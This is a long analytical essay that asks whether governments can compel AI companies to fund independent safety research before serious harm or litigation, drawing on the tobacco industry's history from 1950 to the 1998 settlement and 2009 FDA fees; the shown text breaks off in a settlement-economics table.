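# Does compelled industry funding of research require proven harm and lawsuits first? Tobacco, other industries and AI

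## The argument and the two conditions it sets

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research studies how AI systems fail, how people misuse them and how their makers can keep control of them. AI companies do a large share of this research, and *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) describes them as increasingly opaque about what they find. Several writers on technology policy want the companies to fund more research by outsiders, and they usually cite tobacco as the precedent. In the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, a contract that ended lawsuits by 46 US states, the largest cigarette makers agreed to make payments that supported, among much else, independent research and public education about smoking.

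By then, smoking deaths in the United States had been documented for decades. The practical question for AI is whether a government can make companies pay for safety research they do not control before AI has caused harm on the scale of cigarettes. On a pessimistic reading of the tobacco history, it cannot, because an industry pays for such research only after its products have done serious harm and its lawyers expect to lose in court.

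### What counts as compelled research funding

Compelled research funding is money that a company must pay under a law, a court order or a binding settlement, and that the same document reserves for research. One form is a research levy, a charge set by law on an industry's sales, revenue or output, with some of the proceeds reserved for research. Another is a lawsuit settlement with a research earmark, a rule that reserves part of a fund for that purpose. Much of the money counted as industry support for AI safety is either not compelled or not reserved for research in this way.

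Voluntary grants of any size fail the condition that funding be compelled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation for causes that include technical work on resilience to AI. It also lists $10 million from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact. In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund inside the company, subject to its stockholders' approval. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) gives a valuation of nearly $1 trillion for Anthropic earlier in the year, at which the stake would be worth about $50 billion. It also reports that the companies making such plans had not decided who would choose the beneficiaries.

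In-house research also fails the compulsion condition, and a company can cut it quickly. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on AI safety. Meyer's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (2026), citing the *New Yorker*, puts the actual share at between one and two percent. OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), opens with this episode. It proposes a tax break for companies' own safety research, which would reward them for funding it rather than require them to pay as a levy would.

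General taxes and fines compel companies to pay, but the money doesn't go to research. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes a House bill that would tax AI companies on revenue or on tokens, the small units of text that their models process, and spend the proceeds on jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. The Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019 also paid for no research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026) explains that federal law sends such money to the Treasury. State settlement money can also go to other uses if nothing restricts how it is spent. St. Claire, Kintopf and colleagues (2019), in *What States Preparing for Opioid Lawsuit Funds Can Learn*, calculate that states took in $157.6 billion from the tobacco settlement over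 20 years and were by then spending less than 3 percent of the money on combating tobacco use.

Regulatory fees are harder to classify. Regulated companies pay them to fund the regulator's own work, such as inspection and enforcement. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: funding oversight, correcting harmful activity, and redistributing AI's costs and gains. Some regulators also commission research. The fees spent on it count as compelled research funding only if the law reserves them for research, because otherwise the next budget can remove that funding.

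Who controls the money matters because funders tend to get the findings they like. Hiscott points to studies that found strong correlations between industry funding and pro-industry conclusions. The cigarette makers set up their own research committee in the 1950s, and according to Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco* (2026), its aim was to create enough uncertainty that politicians would not act. Whether companies must pay is a separate question from who controls the money. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a voluntary pool, perhaps 0.05 percent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, from which an independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors. A badly drafted law could instead require companies to pay but give them seats on the board that spends the money.

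### The argument in steps

The pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. In American tobacco, payment came last. Researchers tied smoking to lung cancer in 1950, the Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964, Mississippi brought the first state lawsuit in 1994, and the companies signed the national settlement in 1998.
2. The order was causal. Treating sick smokers cost the states money, which gave them a reason to sue and a sum to sue for. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents, helped bring out what the companies had known. They paid because settling had become safer than fighting.
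3. Other industries behave the same way. Independent research can cost a company sales and supply evidence to people who sue it, so companies use their money and political access to avoid funding it until harm and legal exposure leave them no choice.
4. AI has not done harm comparable to smoking, and AI companies do not yet face comparable losses in court.
5. Nobody can therefore win a research levy on AI companies until that changes.

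No one is known to have made the argument in this full form, though some writers have made parts of it. Frances (2026) expects nothing from politicians and writes in *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* that control over AI companies "will come from legal liability, if it is to come at all." *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*, Frances's earlier interview with the lawyer Dov Grunschlag, gives the reason: with tobacco and opioids the remedy was clear, but political will was too weak to withstand the industries' lobbying and campaign money. Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US consumer finance regulator, takes a milder position and looks to regulators, workers and whistleblowers as well as the courts.

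The closest statement to the harm condition comes second-hand from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He has relayed the view of an unnamed head of an AI company that governments will not step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, adds that the executive saw this as the best case and a larger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe as the alternative. But Russell himself urges governments to set acceptable levels of risk now, in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

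All of these people are talking about restraining AI companies, not about making them fund research, and the two may not be equally hard to achieve. A levy of a fraction of a percent costs a company much less than a rule that keeps a product off the market, but it probably also wins a legislator less credit.

The argument's dates are a matter of record, but its causal claim and its generalisation from tobacco are open to question. According to Third Bit's history, several pressures contributed to the result, including investigative journalism, congressional hearings, health campaigns and the cost of smoking to state Medicaid programs, and none was sufficient alone. Lawsuits could still have been necessary, but determining which pressures the result depended on requires comparing tobacco with other industries.

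A pattern that held in every other industry might still not hold for AI. The essay *Warning shots* argues that politicians could wait for a disaster in earlier industries because their own lives were not clearly at stake, whereas AI may threaten them as directly as a rival power would. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments seem to have understood before any were detonated. The argument has some force, but it depends on politicians believing in the threat, and it applies more to emergency action by states than to making an industry fund research.

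### Harm and liability come apart

The argument sets two conditions for compelled research funding. Under the harm condition, funding comes only after serious harm has been shown. Under the liability condition, it comes only when companies face large losses in court. Tobacco met both in 1998, which makes them easy to confuse, but no state sued for thirty years after the Surgeon General's report had established the harm.

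The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) attributes the success of the tobacco suits to proof that the industry had known smoking was dangerous, suppressed the evidence and sold its product as safe, rather than to proof of the danger itself, which was already well known. If that is right, an AI company could face heavy liability over much smaller harm, provided its internal messages were incriminating enough. Consumer protection law already allows something similar. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading parents about the safety of its products. In *Why We Need a 'Truth Campaign' for the AI Era*, Laroia and Slaiman (2026) expect other cases to follow. Such cases depend largely on what a company knew and what it told the public, so a state may win while scientists still dispute how much harm was done.

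The harm condition is a forecast of what governments will do, not advice on what they should do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments should not wait for strong proof of harm before acting, and shows how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more evidence. This long record of successful delay nevertheless favours the harm condition, because it is evidence that governments do wait. So does the paper's example from AI, in which California's governor and members of Congress from the state opposed a state AI safety bill on the ground that nobody had yet observed the risks it addressed.

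Casper and colleagues also point out that too high a standard of proof makes the proof harder to collect, because some of the evidence that could show serious harm from AI would have to come from the research that a levy would fund. Evidence of tobacco's harm was easier to collect. The researchers behind the 1950 finding interviewed patients in London hospitals and needed nothing from the cigarette companies, while outsiders who study the most advanced AI models often depend on what the developers choose to disclose.

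### Strong and weak readings

Each condition could mean either that compelled research funding is impossible without it (the strong reading) or that such funding is rare, small or short-lived without it (the weak reading).

| Reading | Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition, strong | The money never comes before evidence of serious harm. | One case in which companies had to pay before such evidence existed |
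| Harm condition, weak | Before evidence of serious harm, the money is rare, small or short-lived. | Many such cases in several industries, with sums and lifetimes close to those that followed proven harm |
| Liability condition, strong | The money never comes unless companies face large losses in court. | One case in which companies had to pay with no such losses in prospect |
| Liability condition, weak | Without the prospect of large losses in court, the money is rare, small or short-lived. | Many such cases in several industries, with sums and lifetimes close to those that lawsuits produced |

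One true exception refutes a strong reading but not the weak one. Cases in which a company did harm or lost in court and no research money followed, such as Facebook's $5 billion penalty, refute neither reading, because the conditions concern what must happen before the money comes, not whether it will come.

A true exception to the argument is a case where the law compelled an industry to fund research before at least one of the two conditions was met. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an inspection association, the beginning of what became the TÜV safety inspectors. The response was fast and the harm small, but the case is not evidence against the harm condition, because the founders acted voluntarily and paid for inspection, not research. The conditions should be judged by the state of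 the evidence and the lawsuits on the day the obligation began, and a levy that a legislature passed while large suits were pending may have been partly a response to them. Levies that an industry requested for itself are the hardest to classify. They meet the definition of compelled funding because the law makes every company pay, including the unwilling, but a defender of the argument could fairly reply that most of the payers did not need to be forced.

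Weak readings are harder to test. Showing that something is "rare" requires counting attempts as well as successes, and failed levy bills are less well documented than enacted ones. A defender can also respond to counterexamples by redefining "serious" or "large", which is a reason to define the terms in advance. Harm might count as shown once an official scientific body attributes deaths or widespread injury to the product, a standard tobacco met by 1964 at the latest. Losses might count as large once they threaten a company's earnings beyond a single quarter.

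The argument's conclusion that nobody can win an AI levy before a disaster follows only on a strong reading of the argument. If only the weak readings are true, the argument shows just that the odds are poor and that a levy won early may be small or easy to repeal. Advocates might reasonably try for one even then.

### Two rival views

The first rival view is that voters and legislatures can impose a research levy without help from the courts. Faivre and Cen describe a way to do this in the United States, where Congress can pass tax bills by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while a Senate filibuster can block most other bills. If this view is right, there should be levies on industries that were unpopular but in no legal danger. Such a levy would refute the strong liability condition, but not the harm condition if the public already had good evidence that the product was dangerous.

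Laroia and Slaiman take a position between this view and the pessimistic one. They would prefer governments to fund public education about AI directly, but they turn to the state lawsuits because those offer "a rare opening" now.

The other rival view is that industries pay early when they get something in return, such as public trust, a market that customers consider safe, or preemption, in which federal law displaces state law and spares companies from complying with many different state rules. If this view is right, companies can be expected to lobby for the charge, or at least not to fight it. Tobacco can also fit this view, since the cigarette makers got an end to the states' lawsuits in return for their payments under the 1998 settlement. The pessimistic argument differs in holding that an industry will pay such a charge only for relief from lawsuits.

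## How tobacco companies came to pay, 1950 to 2009

No settlement or court order made American cigarette companies pay for independent research until 1997, 47 years after the first large studies linked smoking to lung cancer. For 43 of those years, the companies funded research of their own choosing. This sequence is the best historical support for the pessimistic argument. Once the first state sued, the research money came within four years.

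### The first evidence, 1950

In 1950, five research teams reported within nine months that smoking was associated with lung cancer in men, according to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome*. All five used the case-control method, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Few doctors knew the method at the time.

The British study, *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950), was one of the two largest. Four hospital social workers interviewed 709 lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals. They matched each one with a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2 among the men with lung cancer and 622 to 27 among the others. Dividing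 the first by the second gives about 14, the relative risk Thun reports for the study. Researchers in 1950 did not yet have this way of expressing the result.

Doll and Hill rejected poorly chosen comparison patients, exaggeration by the sick and interviewer bias as explanations for the difference in smoking, and concluded that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer. However, patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not, a discrepancy that the statistician R. A. Fisher later emphasized. The American study by Wynder and Graham found the same general pattern. According to Doll and Hill's summary, 51.2 percent of its 605 men with the main types of lung cancer had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, against an estimated 19.1 percent of comparable hospital patients.

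Most doctors smoked, and Thun thinks this is partly why the profession resisted the findings. Researchers also had a good reason for caution, because case-control studies rely on what sick people remember. To address this, they ran cohort studies, which record people's habits first and then track deaths. *Smoking Lung Cancer* (1959), an article in the journal of the American Medical Association, gives figures from an American Cancer Society cohort. Each year, lung cancer killed 12.8 of every 100,000 men who had never smoked and 127.2 of every 100,000 who had smoked only cigarettes.

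### The industry's own research committee, 1954

The companies organised a joint response after laboratory experiments added to the evidence from hospital interviews. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and a colleague reported that they had painted cigarette tar on the skin of mice for months. Thun records that about half of the mice developed tumours, some of them cancers. PBS's *A Council of War* recounts that the heads of all but one of the major cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 15 December that year. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) with help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

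Tobacco companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) on 4 January 1954 in a full-page advertisement, TIRC's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), which ran in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people. The sponsors pledged to support research "into all phases of tobacco use and health", directed by a scientist of national repute and guided by an advisory board of scientists with no stake in the industry. They also told readers that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer.

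The tobacco companies chose the board, and nobody known to favour the cancer hypothesis sat on the original one, so the arrangement resembled what many advocates now want from AI companies only on paper. Brandt, in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, says Hill & Knowlton considered attacking researchers personally but dismissed this as shortsighted. The firm decided that its clients needed to control the science itself, and had its staff look for scientists who doubted the link with cancer or had other explanations. At first the committee handled both research grants and publicity. According to SNAC's *New York (State). Dept. of Law*, an archival guide, by 1958 the industry had conceded that one organisation could not easily do both, and it moved the publicity to a new Tobacco Institute.

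The grants mostly avoided the question that the committee existed to answer. Clarence Cook Little, the first chairman of its scientific board, testified in 1960 that the committee had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke was carcinogenic. In a 1989 survey of grantees of the Council for Tobacco Research, as the committee was later called, only one in six said their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health. Some of the companies' own scientists had been less hesitant. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

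This history is consistent with the third step of the pessimistic argument, that companies avoid funding independent research until they have no choice, but only because that step is limited to independent research. The cigarette makers offered research money within weeks of a public scare, before any smoker had brought them to trial, but they kept control of the money for the next four decades.

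### The Surgeon General's report, 1964

In January 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General concluded unanimously that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer in men. The tobacco industry had been allowed to veto any of the committee's ten members, so the finding was hard to dismiss as partisan.

According to the report, lung cancer killed fewer than 3,000 Americans in 1930 and about 41,000 in 1962. Male cigarette smokers died at a rate about 70 percent higher than non-smokers of the same age, mostly from diseases other than lung cancer. The committee gave no total for the excess deaths that smoking had caused, writing that nobody could estimate it accurately. Tobacco thus met the harm condition in 1964 through an official finding that smoking caused disease, without an official death toll. Jha (2020), in *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, estimates that smoking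 killed about 41 million people in the United States, Britain and Canada between 1960 and 2020.

The companies responded with more voluntary money. Tobacco's *Cig Producers Donate 10 Million to AMA Research* (1964), a trade report from February, describes a joint offer by six cigarette makers to the American Medical Association's research foundation. Three of the five scientists who were to direct the work had just served on the Surgeon General's committee, so this programme had a better claim to independence than the 1954 one. But nothing obliged the companies to continue it, and they did not accept the committee's findings. In 1968 the Tobacco Institute was still telling the public that there was no scientific proof against smoking.

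Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. For thirty years after the Surgeon General's report, proven harm led to limited regulation but no federal levy on the companies to fund research. The states did little more, although Californians voted in 1988 for a cigarette tax with a share reserved for research.

### Why smokers lost in court

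Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954, and for four decades they collected nothing. By 1994 they had filed more than 800 claims, but only about two dozen had reached trial. The companies lost two of those trials and won both on appeal.

In the early cases, the companies argued that they could not have foreseen the danger, and several courts agreed that a manufacturer is liable only for risks it could have known about. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law many judges follow, also helped the companies in 1965. Its summary of product liability listed "good tobacco" as a product that is not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful.

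Once the danger was common knowledge, the companies switched to the opposite defence and argued that smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it. The warning on every pack supported them. The evidence that satisfied the harm condition therefore made liability harder to establish, at least when smokers themselves sued. This complicates any argument that harm leads to lawsuits and lawsuits lead to payment, because well-publicised harm can protect a company from claims by its own customers.

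Rose Cipollone's case shows how these defences worked together. Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who had smoked for about forty years, died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first damages a jury had ordered a cigarette company to pay over a smoker's death. The jury also found Cipollone 80 percent responsible. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that federal labelling law barred claims that the companies should have given stronger warnings after 1969, though claims of fraud were still possible. The family dropped the case later that year, after its lawyers had spent far more than the award.

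The companies also defended themselves by making lawsuits expensive. They refused to settle and contested every point, and a law firm working for a share of one family's damages could not afford to keep up for long. If few cases reached a jury, the companies would rarely have to convince one that cigarettes were safe.

### Suing for the state's own costs

In May 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies to recover the state's share of what Medicaid had spent treating smoking-related diseases. Medicaid is the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes.

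Moore's lawyers claimed that the tobacco companies had wronged the state itself. They argued that the companies had profited by leaving taxpayers to cover a cost the companies should have paid, and that a party that pays someone else's bill can recover the money. The companies could not easily respond that the state had accepted the risk of smoking. If the state had instead sued in place of each patient, as an insurer often does after a car accident, the companies could have used the same defenses against it as against the patient, including the patient's decision to smoke.

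The approach changed what had to be proved. An individual smoker had to show that cigarettes had caused one particular cancer, whereas Mississippi planned to estimate statistically how much of its Medicaid spending was due to smoking. The epidemiology begun in 1950 was well suited to that. By the time of the suit, federal health officials attributed more than 400,000 American deaths a year to smoking. Moore also filed in a chancery court, where a judge would decide the case without a jury. The sums were far larger too. A company could treat Cipollone's $400,000 as a nuisance, but not the medical bills of a whole state, let alone forty states.

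The Medicaid theory had weak points. The companies replied that states collected cigarette taxes and saved on pensions and nursing care when smokers died early. They also argued that the law did not let a payer recover for injuries to somebody else, and federal appeals courts later rejected similar suits by union health funds on roughly that ground. No court reached a final verdict on the Medicaid theory, so the companies paid the states without having lost to any of them. Mississippi settled in July 1997, shortly before trial, for more than $3 billion over 25 years, and Florida and Texas settled within months.

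### The documents come out

Discovery in smokers' early lawsuits had produced few damaging papers, and the first large batch came from a leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied about 4,000 pages of the company's papers. They reached the press and a member of Congress in the spring of 1994, around the time Mississippi sued. An anonymous sender also mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. A few weeks before the memo became public, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

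Glantz and colleagues published their analysis of the papers in 1995. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* treats this as the start of research on internal industry documents and the point when public health workers stopped seeing the companies as possible partners. The same article describes a document that bears directly on voluntary funding, a 1989 planning paper written for a large British tobacco company. It showed that the companies knew voluntary agreements did not work. They promoted them anyway, to avoid binding rules and gain access to governments.

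Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers, also broke with the other companies. It settled with five states in 1996 and with many more in March 1997. It publicly accepted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, and agreed to hand over documents, including records of joint meetings between the companies' lawyers. CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reports a later federal court finding that Liggett had left the industry's conspiracy in 1997 and helped state and federal investigators. The court put Liggett's market share at 2.4 percent. Its small size helps explain why it settled, since a large judgment could have bankrupted it and it had little market share to protect.

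Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, pursued the tobacco companies' documents more persistently than anyone else. He sued in August 1994 with the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, and over the next three years obtained more than 30 million pages. The companies claimed that many of the most sensitive papers were confidential communications with their lawyers. The trial judge ordered them to produce about 39,000 of these papers because the companies had used lawyers to conceal research or further a fraud, and the US Supreme Court declined to intervene. The case went to trial in January 1998, and the companies settled in May, just before the jury was to begin deliberating.

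These events fit the second step of the pessimistic argument. The documents undermined the defence that smokers knew as much as the manufacturers did, which had protected the companies since the 1960s. But these events do not show that discovery was necessary. Mississippi had prepared its suit before the leaked papers became public, and Williams had copied the papers rather than obtaining them through discovery.

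### The national deal fails in Congress

In June 1997 the companies and a group of state attorneys general announced a national settlement worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. It would have put $25 billion into a public health trust fund, mainly for medical research related to tobacco. The deal needed an act of Congress because the companies wanted an end to class actions and to punitive damages for their past conduct.

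Senator John McCain's bill to carry out the proposed 1997 settlement grew to about $516 billion and gave the companies less protection from lawsuits than the settlement had. They withdrew their support in April 1998 and paid for a large advertising campaign against the bill. On 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 required, and the bill died.

The failure of McCain's bill is strong evidence for the pessimistic argument. Thirty-four years after the Surgeon General's report, with dozens of states in court and millions of internal industry papers becoming public, Congress still did not impose a national payment that the industry opposed. But the vote can also be read as evidence against the argument, because a majority of senators was willing to proceed and the bill failed because of the filibuster. The budget procedure that Faivre and Cen recommend for an AI tax avoids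 the filibuster. McCain's bill also contained much more than a payment, including federal regulation of tobacco, and a levy alone would have given opponents less to object to.

The attorneys general then returned to pursuing a settlement that did not require Congress to act. On 23 November 1998, the four largest cigarette companies and 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately. The companies admitted no wrongdoing. In the agreement's opening clauses, both sides give avoiding "further expense, delay, inconvenience, burden and uncertainty" as a reason for settling. The states gave up their existing claims, but the companies did not get the general protection from private suits that they had sought from Congress.

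### How much of the money was for research

The first compelled research money came from a smaller case. In 1991 flight attendants who had never smoked sued the cigarette companies in Florida over diseases they attributed to smoke in aircraft cabins. The class eventually grew to about 60,000. Its members had not chosen to smoke, which removed the companies' best defence, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen in 1993. Four months into the trial, in October 1997, the companies agreed to pay $300 million over three years for a foundation to fund research into diseases caused by smoking. They also paid $49 million in legal fees and costs. The attendants received no damages, but they kept the right to bring individual suits, in which the companies would have to disprove that second-hand smoke causes certain diseases.

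Minnesota's May 1998 settlement was worth about $6.1 billion to the state over 25 years. On top of that, the companies agreed to put $10 million a year for ten years into a national research account, mainly for studies on keeping children from smoking. Another $102 million was for helping smokers quit. The equivalent earmark in Florida's 1997 settlement was $200 million for a youth campaign, which was education rather than research.

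Writers on AI most often cite the Master Settlement Agreement, whose research terms are the vaguest of the three. Section VI created a national foundation, now called the Truth Initiative. The companies had to pay $25 million a year for ten years for the foundation's general work, and $1.45 billion between 1999 and 2003 into a public education fund, which the foundation could spend only on education and advertising about tobacco. Further education payments were due only if the signatories kept almost the entire cigarette market, and the payments ended because the signatories soon lost too much of it.

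The foundation's purposes include the "study" of youth smoking and of ways to prevent tobacco-related disease. One of its eleven listed functions is funding research on why young people smoke. The others include school programmes, training for parents and a library. No clause reserves a sum for research. The ten annual payments of $25 million could have provided at most $250 million for it.

The payments to the states were far larger. Before adjustments for inflation, falling sales and other factors, the base payments in the agreement total about $76 billion by the end of 2008, when the last of the $25 million payments to the foundation fell due, and about $229 billion by 2025. Even if the foundation had spent all $250 million on research, that would have been 0.3 percent of the state payments due by 2008 and 0.1 percent of those due by 2025.

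| Settlement | For research | For education or helping smokers quit | Research as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight attendants, October 1997 | $300 million | None | About 86 percent, the rest being legal fees and costs |
| Minnesota, May 1998 | $100 million | $102 million | Less than 2 percent of about $6.1 billion |
| 46 states, November 1998 | No reserved sum; $250 million at most | $1.45 billion by 2003 | At most 0.3 percent of state payments due by 2008 |

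On a strict definition, only the flight attendants' and Minnesota cases produced compelled research funding, a total of $400 million. The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement mainly funded an advertising campaign, with some research attached, so anyone who offers it as a model for AI safety research needs to say which part they mean. State governments had budgets to fill and took most of their money as general revenue, while the flight attendants' lawyers agreed to put nearly everything except their own fees into research. Litigation brought the companies into negotiations, but legislation would have provided far more for research. The companies had accepted a $25 billion research fund in 1997, which was lost when the bill failed in Congress.

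Some terms of the 1998 agreement helped researchers without giving them money. The companies had to put the documents they had produced in the state cases online, index them, and maintain the websites at their own expense until 2010. Researchers now have tens of millions of pages to work from. The agreement also closed the Council for Tobacco Research, the successor of the 1954 committee, and forbade the companies to revive it. Another clause barred the companies from agreeing among themselves to suppress research on smoking and health, but it did not require them to conduct any.

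The companies had no seat on the foundation's board, which corrected the main fault of the 1954 committee. Associations of state attorneys general, governors and legislators each chose two of the eleven directors, and those six chose the other five, who needed expertise in fields such as medicine or public health. In return, the companies got some protection from the foundation's advertising, because the education fund could not pay for a "personal attack on, or vilification of" any person or company. The foundation also could not lobby.

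### The federal fees of 2009

The federal government brought its own case in 1999, under a law written to fight organised crime. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major cigarette companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quotes her finding that they had "suppressed research" and destroyed documents. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that she also barred them from re-establishing their research bodies in any form.

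The ruling brought no research money. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reports that the government first sought $130 billion for a programme to help smokers quit, then reduced its demands to $14.5 billion in total. An appeals court had decided during the trial that the law allowed only remedies against future violations, and Kessler concluded that this ruled out such payments. She ordered the companies to publish corrections, stop describing cigarettes as "light" or "low tar", and pay the government's legal costs. The industry thus paid for research when it settled cases it might have lost, but not after this ruling, its most comprehensive defeat.

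Less than three years later, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. The agency had claimed that authority in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. President Obama signed the law on 22 June 2009, one month after a federal appeals court upheld most of Kessler's decision. Under the law, tobacco manufacturers and importers pay fees that fund the FDA's tobacco work.

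The timing of the fees fits the pessimistic sequence. They came 45 years after the Surgeon General's report and 11 years after the national settlement, when nobody could seriously dispute the harm or the companies' deception. Showing that liability caused the fees is harder. The federal suit could no longer produce a large payment, and the states had already given up their claims. Philip Morris, the largest company and so the largest payer, had supported FDA regulation for years, while its main rivals opposed the bill and complained that it would protect the market leader. This fits the view that industries pay when they get something in return at least as well as it fits the liability condition.

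The 2009 charge is also a regulatory fee rather than a research levy. The FDA has used some of the money to commission studies, but the law doesn't reserve a fixed share for research.

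## Why lawsuits would produce research money, and when they have not

The pessimistic argument that lawsuits were necessary needs a reason why legislatures would not have made the cigarette companies pay without them. Political scientists have a theory of why legislatures tend to leave such industries alone, and economists have a theory of how much a company will pay to end a lawsuit. Neither theory explains why any of the money should go to research.

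### Why legislatures rarely act unprompted

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. A company that would pay half of a new charge has good reason to fight it, while a citizen who would gain a few dollars' worth of safety has little reason to campaign for it, especially since the citizen would benefit either way. The political scientist James Q. Wilson later classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on few people or many. A research levy concentrates its costs on a few companies and spreads its benefits across the public. Wilson thought such policies could pass, but usually only after a political entrepreneur had used a scandal or crisis to get the public's attention, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s.

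The cigarette industry fitted this description closely. Bulow and Klemperer (1998) report in *The Tobacco Deal* that four companies had about 98 percent of the American market in 1997, and that Philip Morris had 49 percent. If Congress had charged the industry $1 billion a year for research and the companies had absorbed the cost, Philip Morris's share would have been about $490 million a year. The research, valued at cost, would have been worth less than $4 a year to each of roughly 270 million Americans, and much of the benefit would have gone to people who did not yet know they would fall ill.

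Lawsuits gave a small group on the other side an equally strong reason to act. Derthick (2001), in *Federalism and the Politics of Tobacco*, traces the state suits to private injury lawyers who approached Mississippi's attorney general. The lawyers prepared the cases in return for a share of any winnings and paid for them with profits from earlier suits, mainly over asbestos, so an attorney general didn't have to ask the legislature for money. Texas's lawyers alone claimed $2 billion in fees.

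Each settlement then made the next one more likely. Cigarette prices rose nationwide when the first states settled, so smokers in other states were helping to pay for settlements that brought their own states nothing. After that, few elected attorneys general could turn down a share. Even six states that had never sued signed the 1998 agreement.

*Bootleggers, Baptists & Televangelists*, by Yandle, Rotondi and colleagues, explains the tobacco suits with a theory about unspoken alliances. Baptists who want a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons make it easier for politicians to pass a ban that bootleggers want for profit, and lasting regulation tends to have both kinds of supporter. The paper extends the theory to the attorneys general and private lawyers who worked together against tobacco. A research levy on AI would have plenty of supporters with moral reasons. The groups that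 would profit from it are mainly universities and research institutes, which are probably weaker allies than lawyers with billions of dollars in fees at stake.

Tobacco's legislative record fits the collective-action theory less well. Derthick points out that federal health agencies had counted 1,238 state laws on tobacco control by 1995, and that 11 state legislatures raised cigarette taxes between 1995 and 1998. There was also no frustrated majority demanding lawsuits. In five polls from 1997, between 64 and 76 percent of respondents said smokers were mainly to blame for their illnesses.

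The theory is consistent with most of this. Smoking bans hurt manufacturers only indirectly, and cigarette taxes give legislators money to spend as they like, whereas a levy reserved for research does not. But legislatures acted against tobacco often enough that the theory is a reason to expect research levies to be uncommon rather than impossible.

### What a company will pay to end a lawsuit

Economists usually treat settlement as a choice between the cost of paying and the average cost of fighting. Allowing for higher prices, a company will accept a payment when

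(1 − t)L ≤ pD + c

Here L is the payment, and t is the share of it that the company passes on to its customers. The chance of losing in court is p, the damages if it loses are D, and c is the legal cost it would avoid by settling. The payment costs the company's owners (1 − t)L, while fighting would cost them pD + c on average. The most the company would accept is therefore (pD + c) / (1 − t).

Suppose, with invented figures, that D is $100 billion, c is $2 billion and t is 0.8. If the company has a 5 percent chance of losing, fighting costs it $7 billion on average (5 percent of $100 billion, plus $2 billion in legal costs). It bears only a fifth of any payment, so it would agree to pay up to $35 billion. If the chance of losing rises to 40 percent, fighting costs $42 billion on average, and the company would agree to pay up to $210 billion.

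| Invented case | p | D | c | t | Average cost of fighting | Most the company accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak case against the company | 0.05 | $100bn | $2bn | 0.8 | $7bn | $35bn |
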